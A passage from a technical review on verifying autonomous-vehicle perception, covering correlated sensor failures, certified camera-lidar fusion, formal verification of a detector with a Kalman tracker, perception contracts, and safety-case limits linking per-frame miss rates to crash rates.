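system failure ≈ ρ × p + p²,

where p is each subsystem's failure probability and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, this is 11 in a million, so a correlation of 0.01 has about the same effect as a common cause behind 1% of the misses.

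Under the most favourable assumptions considered, a direct test that AI perception is safer than human drivers would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million. If there were a correlation of only 0.01 between two subsystems, the test would need 37 billion frames.

Correlations in their experiments were far higher. When two networks classified images of handwritten letters, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 with the same training data and 0.58 with separate data. Changing the network's structure made almost no difference. In a test closer to using several sensors, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was 0.24. With p = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.24, adding a second sensor would reduce misses only about fourfold, instead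 of a thousandfold.

Gottschalk and colleagues stress that these results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do. The networks in their five-angle test were also wrong in 18% to 30% of cases, and errors that common may be correlated differently from the rare errors of a good detector.

Measuring a low correlation between sensors' errors takes as much data as the direct test of joint misses it is meant to replace. An engineer needs about 3,000 independent test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses fewer than one object in a thousand. Showing at the same confidence that two sensors both miss fewer than one object in a million takes about 3 million cases without a joint miss. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a statistical test of the correlation itself.

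Looking for disagreements between sensors, as Kang and colleagues did, does not solve the problem either, because there is no disagreement when both sensors miss the same object. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on physical arguments and on tests in conditions likely to affect several sensors, such as fog or low sun. Joint misses should be easier to find in those conditions, but the tests cannot cover a common cause that nobody has thought of.

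### Common causes in practice

Researchers have found several causes that can make different sensors fail together. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed physical objects that camera and lidar perception both missed, and showed that the attack could work with 3D-printed versions. An object's shape affects both the image and the lidar points, so it can cause misses in two quite different sensors. The result shows that joint misses are possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary objects cause them.

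*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations. This is a more direct problem for the independence argument than fog, because both sensors lose the same information.

Calibration faults are harder to notice because each sensor appears to work normally. If a camera has turned by 1 degree since it was calibrated, it places a vehicle 80 metres away about 1.4 metres too far to one side. The box still fits the vehicle in the image, so a proof about its IoU remains correct. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* found that a misaligned camera rarely led to safety violations, because fusion could correct the error with lidar data. A misaligned lidar was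 among the most dangerous faults, so fusion can correct misalignment in one sensor but pass on a similar error from another.

When one network merges the features, a faulty sensor can make the result worse than leaving that sensor out. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested a camera detector that also receives messages about objects from other road users. When the messages contained large errors, a version trained with perfect messages scored only 0.02 on the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Versions trained with noisy messages stayed close to or above the camera-only score in most tests. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) warns that damage to one sensor's data can severely reduce what a fused detector gets from the other sensor.

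A second sensor that works properly does not always make up for errors in the first. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Even moderate camera disturbances caused severe performance losses, while radar disturbances had smaller effects. The networks apparently depended so heavily on the camera that the radar could not replace it.

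Newer designs try to adjust each sensor's influence. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses a camera, lidar or combined branch for each object, using an estimate of how reliable the sensors are in the scene. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that corrects the merged features of an existing detector. The module improved mean average precision by 4.4% in low light, and performance by 1.2% when camera data dropped out. Such methods can help only if the network detects that a sensor is unreliable, which is difficult when a calibration fault leaves the sensor's data looking normal.

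### Certificates for fused perception

A certificate for a fused system has to cover changes to several inputs at once. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for an attacker who can change a limited number of elements, such as pixels or video frames, in each input. It keeps a small random sample of elements from each input, runs the network on these samples, repeats this 100 times and takes a majority vote. Most samples contain none of the changed elements, so the attacker can influence only some of the votes.

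One test used video and sound to recognise emotions. Each sample kept 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight image frames and eight audio frames, about 61% of the samples contain no changed frame. The attacker can then influence at most 39% of the votes, so the winning answer is safe if it leads by at least 78 percentage points. The method certified more than 40% of test cases against eight changes of each type, while an earlier method that sampled from both inputs as one list certified none. With ten changes of each type, the necessary lead rises to 93 points, which 100 samples cannot establish, so the certified share falls to zero.

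Wang, Fu and colleagues also tested the method on finding the road surface in camera and depth images, but not on object detection. This type of certificate could cover a few damaged pixels, but not a change in lighting that affects the whole image.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies object detectors that combine a camera and lidar. It turns the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way, or places it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away, rather than changing individual pixels. Each movement changes both the image and the lidar points. It certifies either that the system always detects the car with a confidence score of at least 0.8, or that its three-dimensional box always has an IoU of at least 0.5.

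The method extends the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues. It divides the range of movement into small steps, such as 0.1 degrees, and runs the detector 1,000 times at each step with random noise added to both inputs. Let M₁ and M₂ be the largest changes to the image and the lidar points between a permitted position and the nearest tested one, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the noise levels. The median score at any position in between is then at least as high as the lowest score found at this percentile of the tested results:

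Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)).

If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and the percentile is about 16%. Separate noise levels let engineers use more noise for the sensor whose data change more.

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each movement, with 95% confidence. These are the shares of scenes they could certify for the full range:

| Detector | Sensors | Detection, rotation | IoU, rotation | Detection, distance | IoU, distance |
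|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither fusion model is consistently better than the camera alone, although the paper concludes that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones and a fusion model has the best result in every column. CLOCs, which combines the candidate boxes of a camera detector and a lidar detector, has fewer certified detections under rotation than the camera-only MonoCon. FocalsConv, which merges features inside the network, always detects the rotated car but has no certified IoU.

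The lidar detector's zeros for detection may be due more to the score threshold than to lidar. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, all of its boxes had a certified IoU of at least 0.5, but none had a certified score of 0.8. The score and IoU are also certified separately, so for CLOCs under the full rotation, the share of scenes with both certificates could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

The distance certificate comes closer to covering successive frames than certificates for pixel noise do. At 20 metres per second, a car goes from 15 to 10 metres in a quarter of a second, or about seven frames, and the certificate applies to every distance in between. However, the simulation moved only the car ahead, and in a real approach the background changes too. The certificate also relies on an assumption about how the inputs change within each small step, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment.

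A car at 20 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, so a certificate that covers only the last 15 metres can't prevent a collision. Extending it to 80 metres at the same step size would take about 7 million runs of the detector per scene. The images in these tests were only 64 by 87 pixels, so a vehicle 80 metres away would probably be a pixel or two wide.

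## Can a detector and its tracker be verified together?

Researchers have verified a detector together with its tracker, but only for one tracked vehicle at a time and for errors in a few successive frames. The result is not a proof, because it relies on attack algorithms to estimate how easily the detector can fail. Other methods cover longer periods by replacing the detector with a simpler model, so their results hold only if the real detector behaves like the model.

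### Tests on an aerial tracking system

The main example is a system studied at the University of Liverpool, which follows single vehicles in aerial video. The video covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second. Each frame is 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, so a pixel is roughly half a metre wide and most vehicles are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves about 30 pixels between frames, or three times its length, so the tracker depends heavily on its prediction of where the car will be.

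The system finds moving objects by comparing each frame with a background image made from the previous four or five frames. A neural network then uses a patch of 21 by 21 pixels around each object, and the same patch from the three previous frames, to classify whether it contains a vehicle. Where several vehicles are close together, another network locates each one. A Kalman filter then tracks one vehicle, using the detection in its search area that is nearest to its prediction, if there is one.

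Sun and colleagues used a testing tool, DeepConcolic, to alter the images so that the network missed vehicles in one to four successive frames. Some tracks left the correct path and later returned to it. The timing also mattered, since errors in frames 5 and 6 of one track caused a larger deviation than errors in frames 11 and 12. In another case, altering frames 9 and 10 pushed the track further off course than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. The paper gives examples of these effects but doesn't report how often they occur, and this kind of testing cannot rule out a worse alteration.

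### A tree of possible tracks

In *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020, revised for a journal in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues set out to examine every track that such errors could produce in the same system.

They describe the system as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states connected by labelled arrows. Each state contains the Kalman filter's current estimate and its uncertainty. For each detection that the tracker might use in the next frame, an arrow leads to the estimate that the filter would calculate from it. The arrow's label gives how much an attacker would have to change the image to make the tracker use that detection.

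Suppose three detections lie 2, 5 and 9 pixels from the predicted position. The tracker normally uses the nearest one, which requires no effort from the attacker. To make it use the detection at 5 pixels, the attacker has to hide the one at 2. To make it use the one at 9, the attacker has to hide both of the others. If hiding the detection at 2 pixels takes 3 units of effort and hiding the one at 5 takes 4, the three arrows have weights 0, 3 and 7. If the attacker hides all three detections, the filter continues on its prediction alone.

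The arrows for successive frames form a tree, and each path through it is a track the system could report. The tree is finite because the tracker can choose only among the detections in its search area. In one test, the cost was 10.47 for hiding three detections and 20.58 for hiding four, but hiding the fourth moved the track only slightly further off course because the next detection was also inside the search area.

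The model also helps to explain why some tracks recover. In one case, the tracker used a detection from the opposite lane for one frame. This moved the estimated position but did not reverse the estimated velocity, so the filter still predicted motion in the right direction. The other vehicle soon left the search area, and within four frames the track was back on its target.

### Robustness and resilience

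Huang and colleagues compare each attacked track with the original one, frame by frame. The deviation in a frame is the distance between the two filter estimates. It consists mostly of the position error in pixels, although it also includes the difference in velocity. They then define two properties:

- Robustness is the lowest total cost of any attack that makes the deviations add up to more than a chosen limit.
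- Resilience is the smallest peak deviation among the tracks that are still off course at the end.

Higher values are better in both cases. In the experiments, tracks lasted 20 frames, the limit on the total deviation was 120, and a track counted as recovered if its final deviation was at most 1.

A track can meet one of these limits and fail the other. If it is 2 pixels off in every frame, its total error is only 40 pixels, but it never recovers. If it is 50 pixels off for three frames and then returns exactly to the original path, it recovers, but its total error of 150 pixels exceeds the limit. Eventual recovery may be of little use to a system that has to brake for a nearby vehicle during those three frames.

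A high resilience value means that the system can recover from large deviations. Unlike robustness, resilience does not account for how much effort an attacker needs to cause them.

### What the search found

In one scene, the researchers allowed attacks in three successive frames. Their program found 17 possible tracks, including the original. These are six of them:

| Track number | Cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation |
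|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |

Eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceeded the limit on total deviation, and six of those eight never recovered. Track 11 failed under the smallest attack, so the robustness value is 6.81. Track 11 also determines the resilience value of 53.65. About ten seconds after the attack began, track 16 ended up following something roughly half a kilometre from the target.

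Track 3 required almost twice as much change to the images as track 11, yet it hardly left the correct path. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that disturbing more frames can cause a smaller deviation. The result depends on which detection the filter uses after each change, and a larger change can by chance lead the filter back to the right vehicle.

If the costs are correct, no attack on these three frames that costs less than 6.81 can push the track past the limit. But the costs come from the attack algorithms DeepConcolic and DeepFool, and neither is guaranteed to find the smallest change that hides a vehicle. A better algorithm might find a smaller one, so the method is not sound in the sense used for verifiers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger algorithm could change the results.

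A single-image verifier could close this gap. For each patch, it would prove that no change below a certain size can hide the vehicle. The tree search would add up these sizes, and the total would be a true lower limit for attacks of this kind. This may well be feasible, because each patch contains only 1,764 pixel values, fewer than the 8,112 in the small YOLOv2 images that Brückner and colleagues verified.

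Huang and colleagues also leave misplaced detections out of the model because they think existing control methods can handle them. Jia and colleagues' attack with misplaced boxes suggests that these methods can't, at least for a car's camera.

### The cost of the search

The program has to build the whole tree because a track's final deviation is unknown until the track ends. It stores each state to avoid calculating it twice, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of attacked frames.

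Seventeen tracks after three frames means about 2.6 choices per frame. At that rate, 20 attacked frames would give about 160 million tracks, and the 70 frames a car has before it must brake for the stopped vehicle would give about 5 × 10²⁸ tracks. The paper reports no running times and describes the method as suitable for offline analysis.

A better search algorithm would help in some scenes but probably not in all. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a buyer looks for the cheapest set of items that reaches a required total. An attacker similarly looks for the set of frames whose deviations add up to a failure with the least effort.

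### Adding a monitor and more filters

In the failed tracks, when the detector missed the target, the filter either used another vehicle's detection or found none in its search area. Huang and colleagues added a remedy to the system for each case.

The new design also tracks the vehicles around the target, each with its own Kalman filter, to guard against wrong detections. It assigns each detection to only one filter, starting with the most likely pairs. If the detector misses the target, a neighbour's detection goes to the neighbour's filter, and the target's filter continues along its predicted path.

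For frames without a usable detection, a monitor raises an alarm whenever the filter's uncertainty about the target's position grows.

In the scene with 17 tracks, the two changes together eliminated all 16 attacked tracks, and the robustness value rose from 6.81 to infinity. However, a track counts as eliminated once the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm does not find the missing vehicle, and the system still has to respond safely. Ordinary misses also trigger the alarm. If the detector missed the target in 10% of frames without any attack, the alarm would sound about every 8 seconds at this frame rate. The extra filters worked less well when the target was turning, because each filter predicts motion in a straight line.

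The researchers left the resilience value at 53.65, although no attacked tracks remained to calculate it from. Their reason is that a filter that has already switched to another vehicle keeps no information about the original one. They suggest that recovery would require other information, such as the vehicle's appearance or a map of the roads.

### When a box moves by two pixels

The problem is much harder when detections can move as well as disappear. Suppose the earlier Kalman filter, with a gain of 0.5 for position and 0.125 for velocity, predicts that a vehicle will be at 654 pixels, moving right by 4 pixels per frame. The vehicles are 10 pixels wide. The detector reports the target at 660 and a neighbouring vehicle at 647. The target's box is 6 pixels from the prediction and the neighbour's is 7, so a tracker that picks the nearest detection chooses correctly. It updates the position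 estimate to 657 and the velocity to 4.75 pixels per frame.

Now suppose a little noise moves the target's box 2 pixels to the right, to 662. Its IoU with the original box is 0.67, so it would pass a single-image check that required 0.5. But the box is now 8 pixels from the prediction, and the tracker uses the neighbour's box instead. The new estimate is 650.5, with a velocity of about 3.1. The wrong match moves the estimate by 6.5 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for the correct match, and moves the next prediction by 8 pixels.

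A verifier that allows the target's box to be anywhere from 658 to 662 has to cover both matches. If it handles them separately, the estimate is between 656 and 657.5 for the correct match and exactly 650.5 for the wrong one. These ranges are narrow, but there are now two cases to follow, and each may split again in the next frame. Merging them into one range from 650.5 to 657.5 keeps the number of cases down, but the next prediction then covers almost 9 pixels, so more detections are close enough to match and more wrong matches appear possible. After a few frames, the range may be too wide to prove anything.

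For a fixed sequence of matches, a verifier can easily calculate the exact range of the filter's estimate, because the estimate is a weighted sum of the detected positions, with weights that depend on which frames had a detection but not on where the boxes were. Almost all the difficulty comes from the number of possible sequences.

That number grows quickly when the tracker follows several objects. Five tracks and five detections can be matched in 1,546 ways if any of them may remain unmatched, which makes about 3.7 billion combinations over three frames. Most of these would be impossible in a real scene because the objects are too far apart, but the most remain possible in crowded scenes, where trackers also make the most mistakes. As of December 2026, no published formal proof appears to cover a modern multi-object detector together with a multi-object tracker such as SORT.

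### Replacing the detector with an error bound

Verification becomes much easier if the detector's possible errors have a simple description. A perception contract gives one. For every true state of the world, it lists the estimates that the perception software may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the real software's estimate is always on the list.
- Correctness: from any state in a chosen safe set, the vehicle's next state is also in that set, whichever estimate on the list the controller receives.

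If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. A verifier can check correctness without analysing the network, because the check involves only the list, the controller and the vehicle's motion. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that the result carries over to the real system because every possible run of that system is also a possible run of the system in which the list replaces the network.

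Suppose the car in the earlier example starts to brake when its estimated distance to the stopped vehicle falls below 40 metres, and the contract allows an error of 10% either way. In the worst case, the estimate is 10% too high and the car starts to brake at a true distance of about 36 metres. It needs 33 metres to stop, so the contract is strong enough to ensure that it stops in time. If the contract allowed an error of 25%, the car might not brake until 32 metres, which is too late to avoid a collision.

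Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They therefore invert the contract. Given an estimate of the distance and the car's position in the lane, a second network predicts a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. They tested this in a driving simulator with a YOLO detector and a lane-detection network, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it crashed or left its lane in 45, and the correction prevented this in 33 of them.

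In the other 12 cases, conformance failed. According to the logs, the true state had been outside the predicted set, so the controller was guarding against the wrong dangers. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires it to do so at every step. If failures were independent, the chance of ten successful steps in a row would be 40%, although the 33 successful runs suggest that a brief failure often does no harm.

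Contracts of this kind also fit a tracker badly. The allowed estimates depend only on the present state of the world, whereas a tracker's output also depends on earlier frames. If the contract allows the detector to miss a vehicle in any frame, it also allows the detector to miss the vehicle in every frame. No tracker can make up for that, so verification would fail even for a detector whose misses are always brief.

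### Replacing the detector with probabilities

A model that gives each error a probability avoids this problem, because it can treat a long series of misses as possible but very unlikely. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line.

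The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position and heading. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network was correct in 67.5% of images, but answered "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of these probabilities and combined it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

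A program called PRISM then calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn too far. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. According to the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has about a 1% chance of turning more than 35 degrees off course within its first two steering decisions. This usually happens because the controller wrongly turns right, then turns right again because of an error in estimating the new heading. The model has only three headings and five positions, so the figure is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

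The probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate how much this uncertainty affects the final result, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

They also added a check on single images to the analysis of the whole system. They used rules extracted from the network to reject images it was likely to get wrong, then recalculated the table from the 82.1% of images that passed. The share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and the probability of a dangerous turn fell. A local robustness check could serve the same purpose if it were fast enough to run during operation.

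The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see. It also assumes that, for a given position and heading, errors in successive frames are independent. When the aircraft is pointing right, the model gives a 10.7% chance that the network's estimate is "left". Under the second assumption, the chance of this error in three successive frames is about 0.1%. But if low sun causes the error and remains in view, that chance could be close to 10.7%, and the calculated risk would be far too low.

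Newer versions relax the assumption that one table fits all conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each environment condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) gives each probability a range instead of a single value, then uses data from where the system will operate to test whether the model still fits.

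A tracker's hit count and reserved age would be easy to add to such a model because they are only counters. The earlier two-state model of misses is already a Markov chain. The Kalman filter is harder to include because its positions and velocities can take any value, while a program such as PRISM needs a finite list of states.

### Networks that take video

If one network processes several frames together, a verifier can treat the whole video as a single input. *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) does this with VideoStar, which represents a set of videos as an original video plus weighted combinations of others. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) lists VideoStar's results for 215 traffic-sign videos of 16 frames each. For pixel changes of up to one brightness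 level, VideoStar verified 91.2% of the videos, taking an average of 222 seconds for each. For changes of up to three levels, it verified 57.2% and took an average of 1,044 seconds. Each video repeats a single photograph with small movements, so it varies much less than footage of a real approach to a sign.

Varghese and colleagues get tighter results by assuming that a disturbance is the same in successive frames, as it might be for a sticker on a sign. Suppose a neuron detects motion by subtracting a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next. If noise can change each value independently by up to 1, the neuron's output can change by up to 2. If both values change by the same amount, the output stays the same.

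They tested this on a network that chooses one of three steering directions from 30 frames of 32 by 32 pixels. For changes of up to 0.001, the method certified 84.2% of the videos, which is every video the network classified correctly. An older method that combines CROWN and interval bounds certified only 5.6%. The new method's figure is for changes to a patch of the image, an easier task that probably explains part of the difference. They also report a much faster result than VideoStar's on the traffic-sign videos, but that version relies on sampling, so its result is an estimate and not a proof.

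A proof that assumes the same change in every frame does not apply when the disturbance varies from frame to frame. Electronic noise varies this way, and even a sticker looks different as the car gets closer. An earlier paper, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019), measures changes in the apparent motion between frames instead of changes in the pixels.

All these networks give one label to a fixed-length clip. A 16-frame clip lasts about half a second at 30 frames per second, and a proof for one clip does not cover the next. The networks output no boxes and keep no record of individual objects, so a verifier for a multi-frame detector would also need the IoU calculations developed for single images.

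## What should be required of a detector, per frame or over a sequence?

Engineers should work out which sequences of errors would make the vehicle crash and require the detector to keep those sequences rare enough. A limit on the per-frame miss rate does not ensure this. In the example below, a detector could miss a stopped car in 3.8% of frames and still meet a target of one crash per million hours, provided its misses were independent. The same target would allow at most one stopped car in 80 million to go undetected for a whole approach.

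### Working backwards from a crash

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For an automated vehicle, it contains claims about the whole vehicle and about its components. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that safety cases often lack a connection between the two levels. An earlier template, for example, includes the claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

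Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), makes the connection through hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern combines a driving scenario with the series of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. In one pattern, a car is waiting to turn left and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. For each pattern,

crash probability = P(scenario) × P(errors, given the scenario) × P(crash, given the scenario and the errors).

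The total risk is the sum of the risks from all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. To estimate this allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios published by the US road safety agency. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% uncovered.

Engineers can use the template to divide a limit on the total among the patterns as a risk budget, or to calculate the total from measured error rates. Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector. ISCaP divides that factor further by conditions that make errors more likely without changing how the car drives, such as poor light or a crowded scene.

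### Nine misses and then five more

Salay and colleagues analyse one pattern in detail, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) approaches a stopped car. Its lidar detector processes 10 frames per second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car and the approaching car stops braking. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that a 0.48-second gap in braking, or about five frames, can be enough to make a crash unavoidable. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times for this to happen. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the example for a camera detector.

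Fourteen frames last 1.4 seconds, in which a car at a steady 40 km/h travels 15.6 metres. In the worst case the car covers only about 12 metres, because it is already braking. It begins to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car. When the tracker loses the track, the moving car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second and is 19.65 metres from the stopped one. It then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Half a second later, it needs about 15.6 metres to stop with its hardest braking and has only 15.3 metres left.

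The number 14 applies only to this frame rate. If the detector ran at 30 frames per second and the tracker still dropped a track after nine misses, the track would be lost after 0.3 seconds. The gap in braking would take 15 frames, so 24 misses in 0.8 seconds would be enough. A limit in frames therefore has to change with the sensor's frame rate, while a limit in seconds directly gives how long the car can go without seeing the obstacle.

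The calculation also assumes that the car resumes braking as soon as the detector finds the obstacle again. A tracker with a hit count of H = 6 would first need six detections in a row, which take more than 0.48 seconds at 10 frames per second. With such a tracker, nine misses could cause the crash even if the detector made no further errors.

### From the miss rate to the crash rate

Tests on single frames give the probability p that the detector misses the car ahead. ISCaP calls the formula that turns p into the probability of a hazardous series the linking expression. A car that brakes gently from 40 km/h takes at most 55 frames to stop. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in those frames is

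the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The formula is cautious in one respect, because it counts every such series as a crash even if the misses are spread out. Two separate groups of nine misses, for example, would not cause a crash with this tracker.

Salay and colleagues measured p using KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around a German city. When a car was ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. With a margin for sampling error, these rates become 6.7% and 11%. The linking expression then gives a hazardous series in about one in 87,000 ordinary approaches and about one in 485 crowded ones, or roughly one in 10,000 overall.

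Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this risk, although they are rare and the detector missed fewer cars in them. The test set has few crowded frames, which makes the margin for error large. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the calculated risk would have been about nine times lower. In this case, collecting more test data would strengthen the safety case more than improving the detector would.

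The researchers assume one stopped car every 500 metres and arrive at a final probability bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so this bound corresponds to one crash in about 126 hours of driving.

We can work backwards from a target of one such crash per million hours. The car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, or 80 million in a million hours, so the probability of a hazardous series must be at most one in 80 million per approach. By the linking expression, a miss rate of about 3.8% per frame is low enough.

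This generous limit holds only if the misses are independent. Suppose one stopped car in a thousand looks so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. The miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the risk per approach rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. To meet the target of a million hours, no more than one stopped car in 80 million could be missed in every frame, even if the detector made no other errors.

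Salay and colleagues consider independence of errors between frames appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, and they propose separate linking expressions. Independence also depends on what causes the errors. If rain disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, the errors in successive frames may be independent, but if the car's surface reflects the laser badly, the error will recur in every frame.

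*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* leaves out the linking expression and uses the share of frames with a missed car ahead as the probability of a crash on each approach. Its upper estimate for this share is 23%, which gives a bound equivalent to about 18 crashes an hour. The linking expression would have given about 31, because at a miss rate of 23% the detector misses the car in almost 13 of 55 frames on average, and in at least 14 about 39% of the time.

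### An error rate for one collision per million hours

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simpler model for the whole vehicle. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision.) The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, calculate

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation.

The model is applied to drone recordings of cars following one another on German motorways. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if it is slower and the car could hit it within five seconds. Such situations make up 31% of driving time at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h, with a weighted average of 19.9%. About one severe perception error in five would therefore cause a collision.

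According to official statistics, human drivers on these roads have one collision with severe or fatal injuries in about 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues set a target of one per million hours for an automated car. In their introduction, they say this requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵, without giving a unit. Their results table gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ errors per hour, which is the target of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour divided by 0.199.

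An error rate per hour is very different from the same rate per frame. A rate of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour means one severe error in 200,000 hours, or 23 years of continuous driving. If an engineer read 10⁻⁵ as a rate per frame, a detector running at 10 frames per second could make a severe error every 2.8 hours.

The model assumes that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. This is doubtful, since heavy rain can both hide a vehicle and make the road slippery. On the motorway, the assumption can understate the collision rate by a factor of about five at most, because even if every error occurred in a dangerous situation, the collision rate would rise only from 19.9% to 100% of the error rate. If dangerous situations took up only 1% of driving time, the factor could be as high as 100.

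A more serious weakness is that the model does not account for how long an error lasts. Oboril and colleagues treat each frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each. They acknowledge that the two cases differ a good deal in practice and plan to include duration in later work.

In their test of a lidar detector, the estimated time between severe collisions depends heavily on how errors are counted. In 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second", but its later figures fit an hourly rate) and a severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error raises the time between collisions to 2.3 hours. Both times are very pessimistic, because the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle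 was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit.

For false alarms, the paper does derive a limit on duration. On these motorways, a false alarm has to cause emergency braking for more than a second before a severe rear-end collision becomes likely. Even a full second of braking at 130 km/h causes such a collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. This one-second limit applies to what the planner receives. The detector's own limit would have to be much shorter, because with the tracker settings discussed earlier, six frames of false detections can create a phantom that lasts two seconds.

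### Missed in at most one frame of five

Engineers can also limit the number of misses allowed in a short window of frames. SMIRK is an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects the detection if the image differs too much from the training data.

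SMIRK's requirements limit misses both in single images and over sequences. In single images, for example, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Over sequences, in 99% of all windows of five consecutive images, taken at 10 frames per second, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. If SMIRK brakes after one confirmed image, a single miss delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which the car travels about 2 metres at the system's top speed of 70 km/h.

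A detector that meets the limit for single images may still fail the limit for sequences. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 7%, about 4% of windows would contain two or more misses. To keep this share below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 3.3% or lower.

The published results also allow a direct test of independence:

| Pedestrians within 80 metres | Detector alone | Detector and safety cage |
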